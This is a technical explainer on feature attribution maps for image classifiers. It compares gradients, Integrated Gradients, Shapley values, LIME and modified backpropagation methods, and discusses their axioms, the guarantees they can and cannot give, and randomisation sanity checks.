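# Feature attribution for image classifiers: why common methods carry no guarantees, and how explanation quality could be bounded for any classifier

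## What an attribution map is and what a guarantee about one would say

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. For an image classifier, the scores form an attribution map, which software usually draws as a heat map over the picture. The map might be bright over a dog's muzzle and dark over the lawn behind it. Engineers use these maps to debug classifiers, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods. Most start from a plausible idea of what "contributed" means but offer no proof that the bright pixels are the ones the classifier relied on. Such a proof requires first settling what a map measures and which of its properties can be proved.

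### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function. It takes d numbers, one for each pixel (three for each pixel of a colour image), and returns one number for each class. These raw outputs, the logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If s(c) is the logit of class c, then

P(c) = exp s(c) / Σₖ exp s(k), with the sum running over all classes k.

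Explanations usually target a class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability of "dog" can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they generated images typical of a class, so that the optimisation would concentrate on that class alone. Below, f(x) is the logit that the classifier gives image x for the class being explained.

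*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method as a function that takes the classifier, the image and the class, and returns one number for each input feature. A photograph of a dog beside a cat can therefore have quite different maps for the classes "dog" and "cat". Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input such as a black image against which they compute the attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies the baseline by noting that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

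### How the main methods compute a map

The input gradient is the simplest method. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with the linear case f(x) = w·x + b, where the size of the weight wᵢ shows how much pixel i matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any one image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. The map gives each pixel the score |∂f/∂xᵢ|, taking the largest of the three channel values for a colour pixel. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. The score measures how fast the logit would change if the pixel changed slightly.

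Occlusion instead makes a large change to the image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The score of region i is f(x) − f(x without i), where "without i" means that a grey patch or the baseline's values replace the region. Each region requires another run of the network.

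Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the image x and accumulates gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), as the completeness axiom requires.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the pixels are the players, and v(S) is the classifier's output when only the pixels in the set S are "present". Add the pixels one at a time in some order, note how much v changes when pixel i arrives, and average over all orders. That average equals

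φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with the sum running over all sets S that leave out i.

An ordinary classifier needs a complete image as input, so we have to define v(S) for when only the pixels in S are given. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines it as the expected output over images that agree with x on S, and this version is called SHAP. Exact computation requires v for all 2ᵈ sets of pixels. A 100 by 100 pixel image has d = 10,000, so software samples the sets or treats whole regions as players.

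Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took another route with LIME, which fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one image. It cuts the image into super-pixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), greys out random selections of them and records the output each time. Let zᵢ be 1 if patch i stays and 0 if it is grey. LIME looks for the weights w that minimise

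Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)]², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

with the outer sum over the altered copies. D is a distance, so lightly altered copies count for more, and σ sets how quickly that preference fades. The method also caps the number of patches that may carry a weight, at ten in the paper's image example. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that some behaviour lies beyond any such fit: no pattern of present and absent patches can explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Lundberg and Lee later derived the one weighting π for which this regression returns exact Shapley values, and they call LIME's own choice heuristic.

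Several other methods are common. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative signals as they pass back through the network's rectified linear units, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends the output score backwards layer by layer, splitting it among each unit's inputs so that the total stays constant. Grad-CAM weights the last convolutional layer's feature maps by the gradients of the class score and adds them into a coarse map. Learned-mask methods use an optimiser to search for a small region whose removal sharply lowers the score, or which preserves the score on its own.

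### One image, several maps

A two-pixel example shows how much the results of these methods can differ. Let f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂), where pixel intensities range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The image is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a small network with this behaviour to illustrate saturation, where an input has already contributed all it can and further changes have no effect.

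At (1, 1) the sum is 2, above the ceiling of 1, so small changes to the pixels don't affect the score and the gradient is (0, 0). Occlusion also gives (0, 0), because f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both 1, the same as the original score. Yet blackening both pixels lowers the score from 1 to 0.

Integrated Gradients follows the path (α, α), along which f equals min(1, 2α). The partial derivative with respect to each pixel is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 afterwards, so each integral is ½ and the map is (½, ½). The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the pixels can be added. In each order, the first pixel raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each pixel averages ½.

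LIME can give any value in between. If it uses each of the four combinations of black and white once, with no cap on the weights, and measures Euclidean distance, both weights are a/(1 + a), where a = exp(−1/σ²) and σ is the kernel width, which the user chooses. A very wide kernel gives nearly ½, a very narrow one gives nearly 0, and σ = 1 gives 0.27.

The product x₁ × x₂, the running example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), also has a score of 1 at (1, 1), but that score requires both pixels.

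| | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁ × x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| LIME, σ = 1 | (0.27, 0.27) | (0.73, 0.73) |
| Integrated Gradients | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Shapley value | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| White pixels that hold the score at 1 | either one | both together |

The bottom row gives a fact about the functions that a reader cannot recover from an Integrated Gradients or Shapley map alone, because a classifier that needs only one of the two pixels, whichever it is, produces the same map as a classifier that needs both. Gradient and occlusion maps differ between the two functions, but they give neither pixel any credit in the first, which is saturated. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do not always agree with each other. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a black baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated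 Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ while the Shapley value splits it evenly, and they call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

All of these maps are calculated correctly. In their survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a map has meaning only relative to the choices behind it. For instance, moving the baseline for x₁ × x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the Integrated Gradients map from (½, ½) to (0, 1).

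### Measures of a good explanation

Faithfulness is the agreement between what an explanation presents as the basis of a prediction and what the model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local faithfulness, which means the explanation must match the model's behaviour near the image. This aim does not yet specify a number to measure, because "rely on" can mean several things, as the two-pixel functions show, and a proof needs a narrower definition.

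A subset of pixels is sufficient if fixing their values fixes the prediction, whatever permitted values the other pixels take. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), either white pixel alone is sufficient, since x₁ = 1 keeps the score at 1 for every x₂ ≥ 0. This depends on which values are permitted. Many networks, including the one Simonyan and colleagues trained, take inputs centred on zero. If x₂ can be −1, the score can drop to 0, so neither pixel alone is sufficient.

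Precision relaxes this demand to the probability that the class stays the same, given the selected pixels. This probability depends on the fill-in distribution, which supplies the values of the hidden pixels. For example, suppose the classifier reports "object" whenever x₁ × x₂ exceeds ½, and only the first pixel is kept, at 1. If x₂ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the precision is 0.5. If x₂ is white nine times in ten and black otherwise, the precision is 0.9, even though the classifier and the selected pixel are the same.

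That example concerns the predicted class. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) instead use the true class. They define precision as the share of images whose correct label matches that of the original image, among all images in the data distribution that contain the selected pixels. The two versions of precision can differ widely because a classifier may predict the same wrong class for most images containing those pixels.

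Stability means that an explanation, or the prediction it supports, survives small changes to the input or to the selected pixels. Sarpong and Commey list a strict version among their axioms, which requires a constant L such that the maps of any two images differ by at most L times the distance between the images. The gradient of min(1, x₁ + x₂) has no such constant because it jumps from (1, 1) to (0, 0) where x₁ + x₂ passes 1, for example between (0.49, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.50).

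Information theory supplies the last two measures. The entropy H of the class is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the image: −Σ p log₂ p over the class probabilities p, which makes 1 bit for two equally common classes. The mutual information between a feature and the class is the amount by which the feature reduces that uncertainty. If half of all images show boats and half islands, and the sea appears equally often in both, then a patch of sea carries 0 bits. A patch that occurs only in boat images carries the full bit. Wäldchen and colleagues connect this to precision. If a selection method has average precision q with respect to the true class, its features carry on average at least

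H − H_b(q) bits, where H_b(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

With two balanced classes, a precision of 0.9 ensures 0.53 bits and a precision of 0.99 ensures 0.92. The last few points of precision raise this bound a lot because H_b is very steep near 1.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

True-class precision and mutual information describe the selected pixels and the dataset, and neither formula includes a classifier. Gevaert and colleagues distinguish model-centric attribution, which describes what a particular classifier uses, from data-centric attribution, which describes what is informative in the data whether or not any classifier uses it.

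When features are correlated, SHAP can give credit to a pixel that the model ignores. Suppose that f(x) = x₁, and that in the data the second pixel is always a copy of the first, black or white equally often. The image is (1, 1). Under SHAP's definition of v, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so v rises from ½ to 1 whichever pixel is added first, and each pixel receives ¼. If we instead draw hidden pixels independently of the visible ones, the first pixel receives ½ and the second receives 0, which correctly reflects that the model ignores x₂.

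Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records. They trained a linear model on a survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Observational Shapley values, which condition on the known features, still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with the features in the model. Interventional Shapley values, which break that correlation, gave it none.

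Chen and colleagues defend both interventional and observational Shapley values, each for its own purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model. In their test on lending data, changing the features ranked highest by interventional values cut the predicted risk of default far more than changing those ranked highest by observational values. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about one fitted model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, observational values recovered more of the 40 than interventional values did. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) gives a reason for the second result. As a model's predictions approach the true probabilities of the labels, observational Shapley values converge to an explanation of how the data relate to the labels. But most people expect a heat map to show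 which pixels a given network used, and faithfulness to the data is the wrong target for that purpose.

### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee about an explanation is a proven bound on a specified quantity, together with the classifiers, images and probabilities for which the bound holds. "The map highlights what the network looks at" is not a guarantee because it doesn't specify a quantity. For Integrated Gradients, the completeness axiom is a theorem that fixes the sum of the scores exactly for every function differentiable almost everywhere. But it fixes only the sum. Both functions in the table satisfy it with identical maps, so it cannot show whether one pixel would have been enough.

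The range of classifiers a guarantee covers matters as much as its bound. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who tries to infer from an attribution how the model behaves near the image, for instance whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. They grade the inference by its specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models in the class that have the supposed behaviour, that the user correctly accepts it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models in the class with the contrasting behaviour, that the user correctly rejects it. Both measures use the lowest probability because even a poor rule of inference works on some model, so success on a few networks doesn't show that the rule will work on another.

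A probabilistic bound means little unless the reader knows what is random. It may be the choice of image, the values that fill the hidden pixels, or the samples an algorithm draws to estimate a quantity. For example, a guarantee that 95% of images have good explanations does not ensure that a particular medical scan has one.

A lemma by Wäldchen and colleagues has all the parts of such a guarantee. Let q again be the average true-class precision of a method that selects features. Then, for any δ, the probability that a randomly drawn image receives a feature with precision of at least 1 − δ is at least 1 − (1 − q)/δ. If q = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of images receive a feature with precision of at least 0.9. If q = 0.9 and δ is unchanged, the lower bound is 0% of images, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is model-free because it assumes nothing about the architecture, weights or smoothness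 of any network. But it takes q as given, and q depends on how often the selected pixels occur in images of the other class across the whole data distribution.

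## The case for attribution maps: axioms, tests and successes

Sundararajan and colleagues did not trust the available tests of attribution methods, so they wrote down axioms that any reasonable method must satisfy and derived Integrated Gradients from them. One common test alters the pixels that a map ranks highest and checks whether the class score falls. But the score might fall only because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data. Another test measures how much of the map lies inside a box that a person drew around the object, although classifiers can also use the surroundings. In one photograph of a butterfly, for example, Integrated Gradients marked the leaf as well. Every test they could think of mixed up faults in the altered data, the classifier and the attribution method.

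### The axioms

The sensitivity axiom (unrelated to the sensitivity of an inference) requires that if the image and the baseline differ in a single pixel and produce different outputs, that pixel must receive a non-zero score. Gradients violate this axiom when the function saturates. For example, min(1, x) rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, but its gradient at the input is 0. Guided Backpropagation violates the axiom for a similar reason.

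Implementation invariance requires identical maps for any two networks that compute the same function, however their layers are arranged. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The networks f and g agree on every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, passes differences from the baseline back through each layer, so its result depends on where the network subtracts the 1. It gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g, which breaks the axiom. LRP also breaks it.

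The completeness axiom fixes the sum of the scores. Linearity requires that if one network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to any pixel that never affects the output. Symmetry requires two pixels to receive equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the image and the baseline.

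Sarpong and Commey defend axioms as the right basis for comparing methods. A proof that a method satisfies an axiom holds on every benchmark, whereas an experimental ranking may change with the dataset. When two methods disagree about an image, the axioms can also show which assumption they differ on.

### From axioms to a single method

The next step was to argue that only one method fits. A path method moves from the baseline to the image along some route γ and gives pixel i the score

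∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt,

which is the part of the change in output that came from changing that pixel. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, the completeness axiom, linearity and the dummy axiom, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. If a path runs ahead on one of two pixels, they can construct a symmetric function for which the two scores differ. They conceded that averaging over several paths lets in other methods, including the Shapley value.

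They took the first claim from a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a joint project. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the theorem does not carry over to classifiers. A project never gets cheaper when a participant asks for more, so Friedman considered only functions that never decrease, with shares that are never negative. A class score can rise or fall as a pixel brightens, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, which also allows paths that double back. For example, take the function x₁ × x₂ and a path that goes from (0, 0) around the corners (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), back to (0, 0), and then straight to (1, 1). The resulting map, (1.5, −0.5), satisfies all four axioms but gives the second pixel a negative attribution, even though brightening that pixel never lowers the output.

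To exclude such paths, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if moving from the baseline towards the image never lowers the output, no pixel may receive a negative score. The remaining methods, which include Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, average over paths that never turn back. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then proved that each of several longer lists of axioms singles out Integrated Gradients. One list adds affine scale invariance and proportionality. Affine scale invariance requires the scores to stay the same when the units change. Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the pixel values when the function depends only on the sum of the pixels and the baseline is zero. The repaired uniqueness claim therefore holds for readers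 who accept the extra axioms.

Lundberg and Lee have a matching theorem for Shapley values, which are the only scores with three properties once we fix how a set of present features becomes an input to the model. Local accuracy means that the scores plus a constant add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever other features are present, that feature's score does not fall.

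Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a gap here too. Lundberg and Lee had dropped the symmetry axiom as redundant, but their three properties don't imply it. For example, suppose the model is x₁ × x₂ × x₃, the input is (1, 1, 1), and hidden features are almost always 0. Adding the features in the fixed order 1, 2, 3 gives feature 3 all the credit, and this rule has all three properties. The Shapley value instead gives each feature one third of the credit. Restoring symmetry repairs the theorem, but *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) still restates the original three-property version.

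### The horse and the source tag

The best-known practical success of attribution maps came from LRP, which fails implementation invariance. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns in a picture and passes the summary to a linear classifier. On horses the two performed almost equally well, with average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks images) of 81.6% and 80.5%.

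The maps looked quite different. For the deep network they highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag, a small copyright watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked this in several ways:

- They searched the dataset and found similar tags in about a fifth of the horse pictures.
- They removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's decision hardly changed.
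- They pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier reported a horse.

Nobody had reported the tags in almost a decade of using the benchmark. Researchers call this kind of shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was actually reading his questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

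The checks are convincing because they don't depend on LRP. Removing the tag changed the classifier's answer one way and adding it changed the answer the other way, so the tag influenced the classifier whether or not the map is reliable. The map's contribution was the idea of looking in that corner.

The team also found that the deep network recognised some aeroplanes partly from the padding added to make the images square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. The team found this fault by grouping the network's maps by similarity, after people who had looked through the maps for all 20 classes had missed it.

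Integrated Gradients had a similar success outside vision. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, and the method gave identical scores to several atoms with different neighbours. They inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features, which forced those atoms to contribute identically.

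### Maps as measuring instruments

These cases suggest an argument for using maps without a theorem about faithfulness. People used thermometers long before physicists had a good theory of heat. They checked the thermometers against melting ice and boiling water, compared them with one another and learned where they were inaccurate. People could come to trust an attribution method in the same way, if its maps keep leading to predictions that experiments confirm. On this view, it is too strict to require a proof that covers every conceivable classifier, because engineers only need maps that work on the classifiers they train.

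Maps already have uses beyond inspection. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), from Fraunhofer HHI, TU Berlin and other institutes, cites work that uses attributions to correct spurious behaviour in vision models, steer the output of language models and locate the components responsible for a behaviour. It also acknowledges that these uses make the known weaknesses of maps matter more, since an error in a map can spoil any procedure that relies on it.

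The paper unifies methods that pass scores backwards through a network by describing them as a game between two players, who move from the output towards the input. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or chooses an earlier neuron to visit. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. A pixel's score depends on how heavily each player's routes pass through it. Gradients and a family of LRP rules are special cases of this game. On a vision transformer (an image network built on attention), a new variant beat every other method in the comparison at localisation, meaning how well the map falls on the labelled object.

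Sarpong and Commey propose better reporting instead. Their 2026 survey traces the differences between methods to five choices: what a feature's absence means, the reference input, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for sharing out a score between layers. It includes a ten-item checklist that researchers can use to state their assumptions. This would let others reproduce a map and see why another map differs, but not determine which is right.

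The comparison with thermometers is weakest at calibration. A thermometer can be checked against melting ice, whose temperature is known, but nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network uses. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive score outside an object's box by the average inside it, and read a high ratio as a sign that the classifier relied on background. That reading assumes the map is correct. Ranking attribution methods by localisation instead requires assuming that the classifier relies on the object. A correct map for the source-tag classifier would get a poor localisation score because the tag is not on the horse.

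Agreement with an expert is also weak evidence. On a retinal scan, Integrated Gradients marked lesions that a person can see, but a method that marks conspicuous spots might have done the same. The published examples are mostly successes. To know a method's error rate, we would also need to count the bright regions that didn't matter and the important features that the map missed. Researchers have since built more controlled tests by randomising a network's weights, deleting pixels or planting features with known effects.

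### What the axioms leave open

Axioms avoid the calibration problem, but they select a method only after the user decides what it means for a pixel to be absent. The Shapley axioms are statements about v(S), the output when only the features in S are present. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several definitions of v, which replace the absent features with a fixed baseline, average over baselines drawn from data, or average the output over examples that share the features in S. Each definition has its own Shapley value, which satisfies the axioms for that v. The classifier f may still lack the property that a user infers from the scores.

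On data from 442 diabetes patients, averaging over matching examples gave credit to features that the model ignored, here seven out of ten, as it did with Chen and colleagues' health records. The fixed-baseline version correctly gave the unused features zero. Exact matches are also rare in continuous data. If no other patient shares any of a patient's values, any one feature identifies that patient, so v equals f(x) as soon as one feature is known. The first feature in each order therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives all ten features equal scores. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that such differences between versions make the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a reason to prefer one of these explanations.

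Even with a fixed baseline, completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom don't determine a single attribution method. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy them, but for (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, the first gives 180 and 36 while the second gives 170 and 46. Proportionality favours Integrated Gradients, but it is hard to see why someone debugging a classifier should insist on that axiom. The axioms also don't determine which baseline to use. As Lundstrom and colleagues point out, a black baseline makes xᵢ − x′ᵢ zero for every black pixel, so Integrated Gradients gives those pixels no credit even in a picture of a blackbird.

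Even if a user accepts all of these choices, the axioms put no bound on faithfulness. They constrain the total of the scores and how the scores relate across pixels and functions, but they don't require the highest-scoring pixels to be enough to determine the prediction. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets as equally valid explanations of a prediction, which can differ even for a trivial model. Shapley values average a feature's importance over a neighbourhood of the input, while a minimal sufficient subset identifies the features used on that input alone.

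A larger version of the two-pixel example shows how wide the gap can be. Take 100 pixels and let

fₖ(x) = min(1, max(0, x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ − k + 1)).

When every pixel is black or white, this function outputs 1 if at least k pixels are white and 0 otherwise. For an all-white image and an all-black baseline, symmetry and the completeness axiom force every score to be 0.01, whatever k is. Now suppose we keep one pixel white, make each of the others black or white independently with equal probability, and measure precision for the predicted class. If k = 1, the precision is 1. If k = 100, the prediction stays the same only when the other 99 pixels are all white, so the precision is 2⁻⁹⁹. Any method that satisfies the two axioms produces the same map in both cases, so the map cannot guarantee any useful level of precision. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more broadly that, for many model classes, methods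 that satisfy completeness and linearity can be no better than guessing for inferring how the model behaves.

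## Whether a map depends on what the network computes

A map is supposed to describe one particular network, so it should change when the network computes something else and stay the same when the network's predictions stay the same. Common methods do not meet either requirement. An engineer cannot tell a broken classifier from a sound one using a map that does not depend on the network. If a map varies while the predictions stay fixed, part of what it shows has nothing to do with them. Researchers can test for both faults by comparing maps, without knowing which pixels a network uses.

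### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, which destroys what the networks have learned, and recorded whether the maps changed. They randomised their largest network, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet photographs, cumulatively in 17 steps from the output towards the input, and computed a new map after each step. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and kept the trained weights in the others. They did both tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing as well.

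They also shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing images and trained new networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, because the shuffled labels have no relation to the pictures. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, those maps could not be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

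The team compared maps using four measures. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels by score. One uses the signed scores and the other uses their absolute values, since software often displays only the size of a score. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical pictures. The fourth correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps.

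Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, so they passed. Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The rank correlation of its signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the team randomised the top layers, but the absolute scores stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several more blocks were randomised. This happens because the method multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for black pixels under a black baseline, so a white digit multiplied by random gradients still looks like a digit. Someone looking at the map could easily mistake that digit for evidence about the network.

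An edge detector, which has no access to any network, produced pictures much like those of Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues explain part of the resemblance by analyzing a network that has a single 3 × 3 filter and sums the filter's positive responses. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine responses around it are positive. That pattern is constant across a uniform patch and changes at an edge, so the map traces outlines even if the filter is random.

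### Why modified backpropagation redraws the image

Guided Backpropagation differs from the gradient only in discarding negative signals on the way back. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in an untrained convolutional network this is enough to turn the map into an approximate copy of the image. A simplified version of their argument uses one hidden layer, whose unit i computes max(0, wᵢ·x) and adds vᵢ times the result to the logit. The gradient is

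Σ vᵢwᵢ, with the sum running over the units for which wᵢ·x > 0.

If the weights are random, vᵢ is negative as often as positive, and the terms add up to noise. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the terms with positive vᵢ. The remaining vectors wᵢ all have a positive component along the image x, since wᵢ·x > 0, but otherwise point in random directions. Their components perpendicular to x cancel in the sum, leaving a vector that points along x.

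For example, suppose a network takes two pixels as input and has eight units, two for each of the weight vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In each pair, one unit has v = 1 and the other has v = −1. The two units cancel, so the logit is 0 for every image and the gradient is (0, 0). For the image (1, 0), Guided Backpropagation adds (1, 1) and (1, −1) and returns (2, 0). For (0, 1), it returns (0, 2). Each map is the image multiplied by 2, even though the network's output doesn't depend on the image.

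Convolution makes the copying easier because each filter covers only a small patch. For 3 × 3 filters on colour images, Nie and colleagues calculate that on the order of a thousand filters keep the error below 0.1. In their experiment, an untrained convolutional network with 256 filters returned a recognisable tabby cat, while an untrained fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units returned noise.

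After training, the map copies only part of the image. Early filters come to respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. The final layers have very little further effect. When Nie and colleagues gave VGG-16, a 16-layer network, trained weights up to its last block of convolutional layers and random weights after that, Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same map as for the fully trained network. They also made an imperceptible change to a picture of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but hardly affected the Guided Backpropagation map.

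LRP has a related problem. In one popular version, each unit passes its score down to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which sends every starting vector in the same direction. In that limit, the class where the backward pass starts affects only the map's scale, which software removes when it rescales the map for display.

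For example, suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its score to the unit directly below and 40% to that unit's neighbour. After three layers, a starting score of (1, 0) for one class becomes (0.504, 0.496), and a starting score of (0, 1) for the other becomes (0.496, 0.504). With shares of 200% and −100%, the results would be (14, −13) and (−13, 14), which are easy to tell apart.

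Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images. For the methods that converge in this way, the maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1. For other methods it was between 0.4 and 0.8. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative scores influence each other, was the only modified method that passed. When the team removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause of the convergence. A common repair for LRP applies the positive-only rule only to the convolutional layers. With this repair on VGG-16, the randomised layers changed the brightness of coarse regions but not the detail inside them.

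The same team corrected one of Adebayo and colleagues' results, in which a bug in the code had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical even after randomisation reached the early layers. These maps do depend on the early layers, but they lack information about the later ones, which decide between classes.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) give one theorem that covers Guided Backpropagation, the positive-only LRP rule and two related methods. In a wide, random network with one hidden layer, any rule that meets their definition of filtering out negative terms approximately returns the image. The theorem doesn't require Gaussian weights, which Nie and colleagues had assumed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such a map represents the input information used in the decision, rather than a score for each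 pixel. On that reading, the maps can still help an engineer see which parts of an image the convolutional layers let through, but they don't show that the bright pixels made the network choose "dog" over "cat", which is the claim most users care about.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the test's result depends on the task as well as the method. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. The correct map for a trained network marks the digit, and the correct map for an untrained network may mark it too, because random filters also respond to white strokes on black. In that case, similar maps for the two networks are not evidence against the method.

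They therefore built tasks in which a trained network must ignore something conspicuous. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image of a digit, then trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In another task, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labeled each pair according to only one of the photographs. After fine-tuning to about 77% accuracy, the network's map highlighted only the espresso, whereas an untrained network's map highlighted both photographs.

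These examples refute the strong claim that training has no effect on Guided Backpropagation's maps. They are still compatible with the theory, since convolutional layers that have learned to ignore baboons will filter the baboon out. Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues also found that the maps barely changed when they kept the trained network fixed and changed the class being explained. Yona and Greenfeld varied the network instead, so their results do not address that finding.

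Binder and colleagues (2023) questioned randomising a network from the top down. The lower layers keep their activations and, in Zheng and colleagues' summary of the argument, the largest are likely to still contribute strongly to the output. If one hidden unit has an activation of 10 and another 0.1, and both receive random output weights from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the first contributes more in over 99% of draws. A correct map should therefore keep some of its old shape, but the test has no standard for how much. Binder and colleagues also found that randomisation tests rank methods differently from tests that hide pixels.

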